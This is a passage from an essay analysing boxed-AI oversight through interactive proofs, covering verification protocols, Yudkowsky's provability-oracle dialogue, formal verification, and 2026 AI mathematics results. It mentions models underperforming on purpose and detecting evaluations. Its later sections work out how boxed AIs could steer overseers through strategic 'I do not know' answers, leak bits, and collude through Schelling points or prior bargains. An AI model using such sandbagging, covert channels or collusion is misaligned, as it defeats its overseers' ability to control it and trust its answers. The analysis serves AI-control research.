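A proof method "relativises" if it works no matter which outside source the computation consults. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise "in order to be relevant to AI safety". This requirement is too strong for boxed AIs, because the classical methods work unchanged if the overseers ask only formal questions. They fail when an answer depends on something that only people or outside records can settle.

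One way around the problem is to add a second AI that argues against the first. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for a method that needs only one AI and does not assume that it is honest. They could not cover every computation because of an earlier impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. For example, if a program approves a contract only when all 10,000 passages are acceptable, the AI needs to lie about just one of them, and a verifier that checks a small sample will probably miss it.

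The main assumption is therefore that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the answers from the outside source are wrong. Suppose a program uses 10,000 human judgments and is 5%-robust. To change the result, the AI has to misreport more than 500 of them. If the AI does so, a verifier that picks 40 judgments at random and asks people those questions again has at most a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of missing every false one. The verifier can reduce this chance by repeating the procedure.

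This works only if the AI cannot tailor its answers to the sample. The verifier must make the AI commit to all its claimed answers before the AI learns which ones will be checked, and must also confirm that the result follows from those answers. Some protocols do this with checksums. Others use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that the AI computes from all the answers. The AI can later reveal any single answer and show that it matches the fingerprint, but it would have to break the cryptography to change one.

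The paper proves four main results. In the table, ℓ is the number of times the program consults the outside source, and d is the number of stages if later questions depend on earlier answers. The figures are approximate and omit logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the security settings.

| Setting | Sound against | Checks with the source | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
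| Robust, no question depends on earlier answers | Any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, questions come in d stages | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | A fixed number |
| The source follows a low-degree polynomial, with cryptography | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1 | n | log n |

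The protocols that are sound against any prover reduce the number of human judgments needed more than they reduce computing time. With a million consultations and 5% robustness, εℓ is 50,000, so the verifier's time grows with 50,000 times the depth. Cryptography removes this term, but the guarantee then covers only provers with realistic computing power and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard for them. That assumption is questionable for an AI that may be a far better mathematician than its overseers.

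The last setting does not require robustness. If the source's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one check at a random point is enough, since two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that any database, such as the web, can be extended to such a polynomial. But the verifier has to query the extension at points that match no real entry, so someone would have to build and run a service that answers those queries. It is hard to see how human judgment could be extended this way.

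Robustness is the more natural assumption. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on a handful of judgments is not very meaningful. They suggest using redundancy to create robustness, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy helps against random mistakes, but it does not solve the problem in the contract example. Suppose 100 lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, a million judgments in total, and all 100 reject one passage. The AI can reverse the majority on that passage by misreporting 51 judgments, about 0.005% of the total. The verifier would need around 20,000 checks to have a good chance of noticing, which is more than the number of passages. The method therefore suits questions about averages and majorities better than questions where a single hidden flaw is fatal, and a hostile AI would try to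 hide such a flaw.

### Rewinding the AI

The overseers of a boxed AI have an advantage over ordinary verifiers because they control the computer the prover runs on. They can save the AI's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the AI will have no memory of the first.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a new type of proof, the rewindable interactive proof. It also assumes a robust computation and works roughly as follows.

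1. The AI runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the answers it received from the outside source. It encodes the record so that any two different records would differ in many places.
2. The AI keeps the encoded record to itself, and the verifier saves the AI's state.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read one symbol of the record, it restores the saved state and asks for that symbol alone.
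4. From a small number of symbols and some further exchanges, the verifier confirms that the record fits the program and the claimed output.
5. The verifier picks some of the recorded consultations at random and puts the same questions to the outside source itself.

The AI gives every reply from the same saved state, so its answer about one symbol cannot depend on which other symbols the verifier has asked for. The effect is the same as if the AI had written down the whole record before the questioning began. The fingerprints in *How to Avoid Debate* serve the same purpose, but rewinding needs no cryptography, and the proof is sound even against an AI with unlimited computing power.

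Guan and colleagues see this as a growing advantage. They cite recent AI-generated results, still under review, that would refute a standard conjecture about how hard some NP problems are. A further result, which depends on those claims, would weaken a widely used type of cryptography. These results are a reason not to base a box's safety on assumptions about what an AI cannot compute, although they don't directly affect the fingerprints.

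Rewinding works only if the AI remembers nothing from one question to the next. Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier does not rewind, so a single overlooked file would be enough for the AI to cheat. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the AI uses.

Their main theorem gives an error of at most 1/3 per run, and 26 runs bring it below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Each run needs about 1.8/ε checks with the outside source, or 36 for a 5%-robust computation (ε = 0.05). The verifier reads the program once in advance. After that, its running time depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the computation, whereas in the earlier protocols it could grow as a higher power of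 that size.

Guan and colleagues tested the resources needed for such proofs on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The outside source was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of an image at a time and recognised the digit in 59.4% of random trials. A program queried the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it chose a given digit for a majority of them. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, and the error was always below 2⁻⁴⁰.

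The verifier typically consulted the classifier between 74 and 80 times, regardless of the number of views, because these computations were about 31%-robust, meaning that a dishonest prover would have to falsify almost a third of the votes to change a result. The chance that about 77 random checks would all miss the false votes is below 2⁻⁴¹. At the largest size, the program consulted the classifier 840,000 times as often as the verifier did.

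The savings in time were smaller. With 256 views, verification took about 7,000 times as long as running the program directly, and it was faster only above roughly seven million views. With 67 million views, verification took 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time for a direct run, while the prover needed about 0.9 seconds, or 59 times as long as a direct run. These ratios understate the benefit for sources that are slow to consult, because the program looked up the classifier's answers in a precomputed table. If each consultation took a lawyer an hour, the number of consultations would matter far more than the computing time.

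The experiment measured how much work verification takes when the prover is honest. Only the theorem supports the claim that a dishonest prover would fail. Guan and colleagues chose the 50 images partly for their robustness, so the results do not show that realistic tasks are robust. They concede that a verifier could estimate a simple majority on its own by sampling about as many views as it checked in the protocol. It would need the AI only for programs that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions.

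A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system, on a calculation that uses no outside source. The rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, partly because it did not have to compute fingerprints. Neither experiment counts the overhead of saving and restoring the prover's state. For a large AI model, whose state the verifier would have to restore before every question, that overhead could be considerable.

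Both papers assume that the overseers have a description of the computation but lack the time or computing power to run it. Chen, Kalai and Xi's open problems include the case of a task that nobody knows how to specify.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Carlson proposed in 2021 using interactive proofs to question an AI about its own safety, which is much more ambitious than using them to check its answers. Carlson hopes that people could verify the first generation of human-level AIs this way, and that each generation could then verify its more powerful successor.

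The proposal requires someone to identify a property to prove (such as agreement with human values), find or invent an interactive proof method for it, express the property in a form the method can handle, and supply suitable random numbers. Carlson suggests expressing the property by translating the rules of the system that controls the AI's behaviour into prime numbers, so that methods from number theory apply.

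One model is the computer scientist Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. If a number is not prime, each random trial has at least a 3/4 chance of showing this, so the chance that the number passes 50 trials is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Carlson envisages similarly small error probabilities for claims about safety and, following Rabin's remark about his own test, suggests that a product with such a low failure rate would be insurable.

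But Rabin could prove his bound because "prime" has an exact definition. Nobody has exactly defined a safe AI, let alone proved that random questions will expose an unsafe one three times out of four. Carlson acknowledges part of this problem, calling the argument for safety across generations a "weak" proof because the field has no precise definition of safety. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in two of the four requirements, choosing the property and expressing it formally, which someone must meet before an interactive proof can begin.

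If engineers could write a formula that is true exactly when an input makes the AI's control program take a forbidden action, the sum-check protocol could be used to prove that the formula has no solution. The proof would cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of trying. Such a formula is easy to define for a small program and a short list of forbidden commands, although the prover might need to do an enormous calculation. Nobody knows how to write one for "never harm anyone", because whether a command harms someone depends on the world outside the program. An error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would apply only to the claim that the program never issues a command on the list, and the list could still omit a harmful one.

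## The objection that safe answers are useless

An AI can prove only what somebody has stated exactly, and people have not managed to do this for most of their worries about AI. A very safe box might therefore be no help against the danger that led its overseers to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment.

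### How the box becomes safe

Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safe. Bob replies that its safety is limited by its builders' ability to give it that goal and no other. He adds that an AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a time. Bob calls such a result a "pivotal achievement" and doubts that a question-answering AI could match it. It could do so by writing the program for the more powerful AI, but then it would be no easier to build safely than that AI. Alice therefore needs both a large gain in safety and a plan for using the answers.

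She gets the safety by dealing with Bob's worries one at a time.

| Bob's worry | Alice's repair |
|---|---|
| The AI could act on the world | Seal it in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers |
| It could alter the radio waves through the currents in its circuits | Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware |
| It could manipulate the people who read its answers | Tell it nothing about humans |
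| It could work out a great deal from its own code | Allow only answers of a few bits |
| It could signal by choosing when to reply | Fix the time of every reply |
| It could pick the answer that helps a hostile AI | Accept only proofs of theorems chosen in advance |

The last repair comes from an argument about how useful a few bits can be. Alice wants to ask the AI which of two policies would better rescue the world from the danger of hostile AI, a question it can answer with one bit. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could coordinate with hostile AIs that do not exist yet and name the policy that favours them. The AI does not have to prove its answer, so it is free to name either policy.

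Alice then restricts the AI to proving theorems that the overseers chose beforehand, using the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI sends its proof to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. This is the one-round protocol without the option of a disproof. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but says it is now useless.

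### Finding the theorem to ask about

Alice protests that they could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years, and he more or less agrees. He says some fields would be decades ahead, but his own would have gained a week or a month.

Bob studies the mathematics of safe AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers rarely had to wait for a proof once they knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and according to Bob, no such wait had lasted more than about a week. "Most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them," he says.

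So Alice suggests letting the AI propose the theorems. It might show them the form of a "tiling agent", which can build successors that keep its goals. This makes Bob very worried, because the AI would be outlining a framework for future AIs and could hide a trap in the outline while proving something true about it. An AI built on that framework might give in to blackmail, or to a Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises or threatens something so enormous that it outweighs its tiny probability. A proof checker would not detect the trap, because it confirms only that the theorem follows from the axioms, not that the definitions in the theorem describe a safe AI.

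The AI can also send a lot of information through its choice of theorem. If it picks one from a list of a million, it sends about 20 bits, and if it composes its own, it can send as many bits as the theorem can hold. All the repairs in the table were meant to close channels like this.

Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should say explicitly how they would use it to save the world. He expects that most concrete plans will be either not very safe or not very useful.

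The seven-day figure is weak evidence for a general claim. It is an insider's estimate about a small field whose central concepts nobody had yet defined, and a theorem prover would help least in such a field. Bob's standard of usefulness is also very strict, since a box that sped up medicine by decades could still fail it. But even if we reject that standard, a box does nothing about other people's unboxed AIs unless its answers help to deal with them.

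### What a good solver could do

A comment on the dialogue points out that the device is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula, such as the one with three switches, and looks for a setting that makes it true. The device can solve formulas because "This formula has a solution" is a theorem, and the solution proves it. A SAT solver can also find proofs if each bit of a possible proof of a given length becomes a variable and the checker's rules become conditions on those variables. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the theorem has a proof of that length.

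A boxed AI can still be useful if it only gives answers that people can check. Suppose engineers want a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and is smaller than their best one. The requirement fits in one line, but there are far too many possible circuits to try them all. A simple program can test any circuit the AI proposes on every pair of inputs, because there are only 65,536 pairs. Nobody could test every pair of 64-bit numbers, but the AI could supply a proof that the circuit is correct.

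The engineers could use Christiano's bit-by-bit search to get the circuit itself. Another comment on Arbital suggests the same method, provided the AI always does its best to answer.

The 2022 proposal for the IP-Oracle goes further by listing uses for such a machine. It assesses each use on whether it is possible and whether it would be pivotal, by which Bob means that it would end the danger.

| Use | Possible? | Pivotal? |
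|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding security holes, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Improving the capability of AI | Probably | No |
| Making AI systems easier to understand | Unclear | Maybe |

The author is confident about some uses, but unsure about any that might end the danger. The more certain uses could bring the AI's owners money and power, but they have a drawback, because if the capability became public, it would probably draw more investment into AI.

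An exact specification might be possible for nanotechnology, because chemistry and physics follow mathematical laws. The author did not feel qualified to judge how hard the specification would be to write, or how much of the design work it would leave to the AI. The second doubt is more serious, because if engineers have to work out every reaction a device must perform before they can specify it, they have already done much of what they wanted the AI for.

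To make AI systems easier to understand, the overseers would ask for the best-performing program within a class of programs that people can follow. The oracle could not substitute a malicious one. But the program that scores best on a measure can still be unsafe if the measure leaves something out. Somebody would also first have to define "programs that people can follow".

The author concedes that the main obstacle is the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions people want to solve, and Bob would agree. The remaining dispute is over how many valuable questions people can already state exactly, and AI systems have recently provided a good deal of evidence on this.

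### Mathematics that a computer has checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company gave the model.

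One of the claims concerns Alice's own example, the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model produced a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, but mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it, in a post that appears in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Alice's prediction that an AI could take mathematics a long way now looks rather good, though it is the only one of her predictions that Bob did not contest.

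Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The share is smaller among all manuscripts, including the supporting ones, at 162 of 722 according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the remaining manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The checker matters because a complete Lean proof could not have contained such a step. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

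Independent checking has been slow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and just one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. A box that released only checked answers would have held all of those back.

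The model found the proofs, and it may also have posed some of the questions. OpenAI's team compiled test sets of unsolved problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times. But several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these itself, Infobae reports. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked.

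Who chose the problems matters to the dispute between Alice and Bob. If people chose them, the release shows that mathematics has many questions ready to put to a boxed AI. If the model chose some of them, it did the work that Bob called the hard part, and he feared leaving that work to a boxed AI that nobody trusts.

Someone also has to translate each question into formal language. An earlier release, from August 2026, shows how people and a model can divide the work. It contained ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. An OpenAI passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* says that people wrote up the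 arguments with the model's help and the model then formalized them.

Quartz (2026) notes that the August proofs contain no "sorry", which marks a missing step in a Lean proof. A reader who trusts the checker can therefore skip the proofs in the 249-page manuscript and read only the formal statements of the ten results.

If the AI is not trusted, people have to do this reading carefully themselves. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b" looks true, but it is false in Lean because when a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. A theorem that contains such a subtraction may mean something other than its author intended, and the checker will accept a valid proof of whatever the text actually means.

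A public leaderboard for AI systems comes closer to the division of labour that a box needs. On Lean's own site, anyone can submit problems, each statement is reviewed before it is accepted, and a program checks the solutions. Most of the problems use definitions already in Lean's mathematical library, with perhaps a page of additional setup, and problems with a known solution are preferred. These conditions are more favourable than those for a theory of safe AI, which would need new definitions, with no earlier result to show whether they were the right ones.

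Experts can also pose the questions and let the AI answer in ordinary mathematical prose, as specialists did in First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems. Other specialists then have to check the answers, and correctness is "hard to establish without expert review", according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). For this reason, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had language models attempt open problems directly in Lean.

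Even a correct result may be less useful to a mathematician than a circuit is to an engineer. According to Infobae, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand one of the October papers, though it dealt with one of his favourite problems. Instead of a paper, a strict box would have given him only the word "proved", and a bit-by-bit search would have given him a formal proof with no explanation.

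### Software with a proof attached

Programs are a better test of the objection, because people can use a program without understanding how its author thought of it. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that instead of deploying their most powerful neural networks, people should have the networks learn new algorithms and then write them as ordinary programs with proofs.

Tegmark calls the method vericoding. A person writes a formal specification of what the program should do, the AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. He reports that AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that a program written by a person meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. He gave these figures in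 a talk of a few minutes and did not describe how demanding the specifications were.

Specifications are easy to get wrong, even for a task as simple as sorting a list. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order." Adding "every item in the input appears in the output" still allows a program to invent extra items. The specification has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Most programmers would work this out, because they know exactly what sorting means. They would have no such standard for a program that advises patients or runs a power grid, so they could leave out a requirement without noticing.

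Tegmark conjectures that a more intelligent network can turn a larger fraction of its knowledge into programs. Cats cannot write down any of what they know, people can write down some of it, and a superintelligent AI might manage much more. This may well be true, but Bob's complaint was about people's ability to write specifications, and the conjecture gives no reason to think that will improve.

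People can state the requirements for some important software. Tegmark's group is working with the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app. Cryptographers have defined exactly what it means for an eavesdropper to learn nothing from a message, so the specification can build on decades of human work.

Verified software is also a partial answer to Bob's question about saving the world. A hostile AI trying to escape a box or break into a bank would look for programming errors, and proofs can rule out whole classes of them. This would make some attacks harder, but it would not stop an AI that persuades people, or prevent anyone from building one.

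Vericoding, as Tegmark describes it, is less strict than the protocols for a boxed AI because the whole program the AI writes leaves the box. Many programs meet the same specification, and a hostile AI can choose among them. If the specification for a sorting program covers only the output, the program could still leak the contents of the list by running faster on some lists than on others. The overseers would have to forbid this explicitly or use a search that takes the choice away from the AI, which would require many more rounds.

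### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, avoid much of the difficulty by applying proofs to decisions that already have written rules. In their scheme, which they call proof-carrying output, an AI returns each answer with a proof that it complies with a rule. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes the rule as a formula φ that a program can evaluate. If x is the input and y the AI's answer, the answer complies exactly when

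φ(x, y) = 1

Suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000. For an income of 35,000, φ accepts only the answer 5,000, so the AI has nothing to choose. A rule for self-driving cars, such as "always stay at least two seconds behind the car in front", accepts many ways of driving. The AI can choose among them, and the proof does not show that it has chosen a good one.

Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. Before acting on an answer, the user runs an independent proof checker and then records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The commitment keeps these details secret and prevents the user from changing them later. The user opens it only for an audit, and no one can then deny what the AI answered or claim that a different rule applied.

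In this scheme, the authority writes the specification and the AI finds the proof. To make proofs easier to find, Avni and colleagues suggest that authorities also publish small language models trained on standard cases and their proofs. They say explicitly that the scheme does not cover free-form prose or check whether the inputs are genuine and the specification is correct. If a payslip is forged, or the published formula misstates the tax law, the tax will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

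### Where the objection still holds

Bob's claim that the box is useless is too strong for questions that people have already stated exactly. There are more such questions than the dialogue suggests, including open problems in mathematics, circuits, cryptographic software and decisions under written rules. After the 2026 results, it is also hard to argue that finding the proofs is a minor part of the work, since mathematicians had failed for decades to solve some of the problems.

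The objection still largely holds where writing the specification is most of the work, as it may be for nanotechnology. An AI could draft the specification, but without a proof that the draft says what they want, the overseers would have to judge a long technical document from an author they do not trust, which the box was meant to make unnecessary. The protocol works best when the specification is a short statement in familiar terms.

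The objection applies in full to the questions Alice originally wanted to ask: which policy would make the world safer, whether an AI shares human values, and whether a design for a future AI contains a trap. Nobody can yet write any of these as a theorem, and better provers do not change that. None of the results from 2025 and 2026 came from a proof about such a question.

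## Whether "I do not know" lets the AI steer its overseers

Overseers cannot forbid a boxed AI to say "I do not know". Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof within the length limit, and even a very capable AI will miss some of the proofs that exist. If the overseers required a submission every time, an AI without a proof would send an invalid one, and the channel would give the same output as for "I do not know". So an AI that has a proof can always respond as if it had none.

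The commenter apophenia noted under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the option to answer "I do not know" lets the AI send "choosable bits". Another commenter, on Arbital, warned that an AI that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway". In recent tests, some language models have underperformed on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it.

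### One silence in a search

In the three-switch example, an AI that withholds 010 at the first question diverts Christiano's bit-by-bit search to 101. The table shows that search through to its end.

| Question to a new AI | Solutions that would pass | What the AI does | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution that begins with 0? | 010 | Withholds it | no |
| Is there a solution that begins with 10? | 101 | Sends it | yes |
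| Is there a solution that begins with 100? | none | Has nothing to send | no |
| Is there a solution that begins with 101? | 101 | Sends it | yes |

The overseers see only the first and last columns. One "no" is a lie and the other is honest, but they look the same.

In a longer search, AIs that act together can lead the overseers to any solution of the given length. They answer when the solution they want has a 0 in the next position and stay silent when it has a 1. If there are about a thousand solutions, this gives them ten bits of influence, and if there are 2¹⁰⁰, it gives them a hundred. The checker still rejects every wrong solution. But if the solutions are designs for a power grid's control software, and a few have a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out, the AIs can make sure the overseers get a flawed one.

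Answering "I do not know" can also steer overseers who are not running a search. Suppose they ask for a proof that design A meets its specification, and the AI answers "I do not know". They then ask about design B, and the AI supplies a proof. The AI has chosen the design without saying anything false. The 2022 proposal for the IP-Oracle treats this as a possibly fatal problem, because a series of "I do not know" answers could lead the overseers step by step into a plan that suits the AI.

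### Counting the leak

Suppose the overseers put a fixed list of questions to the AI, and it could prove an answer to k of them. It can answer or abstain on each of those k questions but must abstain on the rest, so it can produce 2ᵏ different patterns of answers and abstentions, which can carry k bits of information. This is a simple calculation, not a published result. With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 patterns, enough to encode any four-letter word.

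The overseers can reduce the number of possible patterns by ending the session at the first abstention. The AI can then abstain at any one of the k questions or at none, which leaves k + 1 patterns. For k = 20, that is 21 patterns, or about 4.4 bits.

The session also ends when an honest AI does not know an answer. An honest AI with a 90% chance of being able to answer each question would answer about eight on average before the session closed. A more lenient rule allows a few abstentions. The table compares three rules for a session of 20 questions. The bits are for the worst case, in which the AI could have answered every question, and the last column gives the chance that the honest AI with the 90% chance per question finishes without triggering the rule.

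| Session ends at | Patterns | Bits | Honest AI finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 1,048,576 | 20 | 100% |
| The third abstention | 1,351 | 10.4 | 68% |
| The first abstention | 21 | 4.4 | 12% |

The saving disappears if the overseers ask the remaining questions in a new session, because the AI then has all 2ᵏ patterns again. The overseers also have to assume the worst case for k, because they can't know k without knowing which questions the AI could have answered.

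The number of bits measures how much the AI can choose, not how much harm it can do. Even one bit is too many if it determines which of two designs people build and one of them is dangerous, while twenty bits are harmless if nobody reacts to the pattern.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano thought the threat of punishment would stop any AI from using this freedom. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he argued that the scheme could fail only if one AI sacrificed itself for the others. He was willing to let the AIs talk freely, because "they have nothing to gain by cooperating". By the time an AI has to choose, no other AI can save it from punishment.

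Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the AIs could cooperate without contact. Each could work out that the others were in a similar position, predict what they would do, and settle on the same plan. They would not need to share goals, he wrote, as long as each did better by coordinating.

Christiano's supporters disputed whether the AIs would do better. The standard model of this kind of situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners who cannot communicate each choose to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. jimrandomh replied to Yudkowsky that the boxed AIs are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each of them prefers the outcome in which everyone answers. An AI that cares most about avoiding punishment gains nothing from a joint plan that gets it punished.

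Christiano also asked how AIs with different goals could strike a bargain at all, such as why an AI that wants paperclips should give up ten of them so that another AI can save ten lives. A commenter called nshepperd replied that AIs that want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons could send only proofs that carry a harmful message, to get a new AI released that would make some of each. Each AI would get less than if it ruled the world alone, but more than nothing. Christiano agreed that this would break the scheme if it were possible, but relied on his assumption that the AIs care more about the overseers' reward now than about any share of the world later.

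jsteinhardt suggested that the AIs could also agree on a plan without discussing it, by all aiming for something canonical, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains some pernicious message. This is a Schelling point, an option that each AI chooses because it expects the others to find it equally obvious. jsteinhardt thought the overseers could deal with the problem by giving the AIs conflicting goals or by asking only questions with a unique answer. Vladimir Nesov was more pessimistic and advised thinking of all the AIs as making a single decision that fixes what each of them does.

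### Choosing as if for every copy

Nesov's advice makes little sense in causal decision theory, under which an agent should pick the act with the best effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of itself, such an agent will betray the copy, because its choice has no effect on what the copy does and betrayal gives it a better outcome either way. The copy reasons identically, so both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

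Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the same procedure is also running elsewhere. Since the copy will do whatever the agent does, the choice is between mutual silence and mutual betrayal, and mutual silence has the better result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that the theory's defenders judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which he invoked against Christiano, is an earlier theory of the same family. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* describes the kind of deal such agents could make, in which each predicts what the other wants and does it, even if they cannot communicate with or affect each other.

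Christiano later recognised that his defence assumed the causal view. In a note added to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he compared the defence to an argument about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. The causal argument is that you should take both boxes because the money is already there or not, but people who follow it nearly always leave with only a thousand dollars. Christiano rejects that argument, and he conceded that his claim that a rational AI would always submit its proof relied on similar logic.

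The note adds that nobody could prove a statement of the form "a rational agent will do X", even for an AI that only wants someone to press its reward button. Such an AI might hold back because it suspects that it is a simulation, and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI holds back.

### A bargain made before the facts are known

More than a year after the post, Wei Dai wrote the comment that Christiano later singled out. Dai asked whether Christiano still believed the argument in light of a puzzle from *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Wei Dai, 2012). In the puzzle, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because it is odd, the AI controls a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, an AI that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could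 hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples AI now asks for control of the universe, arguing that the two would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit.

Before knowing the digit, the paperclip AI would have wanted the deal. If each AI keeps what it gets, the paperclip AI expects half of 10¹⁰ paperclips. If they swap, it expects half of 10²⁰, ten billion times as many. Once it knows the digit, honouring the deal means giving up 10¹⁰ paperclips and getting nothing in return.

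Dai suggested that boxed AIs might commit themselves in the same way before looking for a proof, when none of them knows whether it will win or lose. Christiano's faster search provides an example that follows from the rules, though neither he nor Dai gave it. Suppose the overseers run the binary search over 2⁴⁰ possible lengths, with a new AI for each of the 40 questions, and the shortest proof has 10,000,000 bits. If every AI answers when it can, 14 of the 40 receive a limit that is too low, and the overseers punish them.

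Now suppose the first AI, whose limit is about 550 billion bits, stays silent. The overseers conclude that the shortest proof is longer than that, so all 39 later limits are above 550 billion bits. Every later AI can easily meet its limit, and the overseers punish one AI instead of 14.

jimrandomh was right that an AI has nothing to gain from silence once it has received the first question. But an AI that does not yet know which of the 40 questions it will receive faces a 35% chance of punishment if all of them answer, and a 2.5% chance if the first one keeps quiet. All 40 would sign up to the second plan in advance. If they are the kind of agent that acts as it would have agreed to act, they don't need a meeting to do so.

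Even though these AIs care only about their own punishment, as Christiano assumed, the overseers end up with a length of 550 billion bits instead of 10 million. The search for the right number of random constraints gives the AIs the same incentive, because one false "no" makes every later question easier to satisfy. The slow search for the length does not, because staying silent there only adds one more punishment to the total.

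Christiano replied to Dai that he had learned much since writing the post, and said, "This scheme doesn't work." In a second note, on the post itself, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to Dai and another commenter, cousin_it. cousin_it had the broader worry that an AI that considers every world in which it might be running could guess from its own code that humans keep many AIs in boxes, or that aliens have built an AI that would make a useful ally. It could then conspire with AIs it has never met. An anonymous commenter replied that such feats would take unlimited memory and time, and are a poor guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

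The retraction concerns the incentives and not the proof checker, so it casts doubt only on a "no".

### How much the objection assumes

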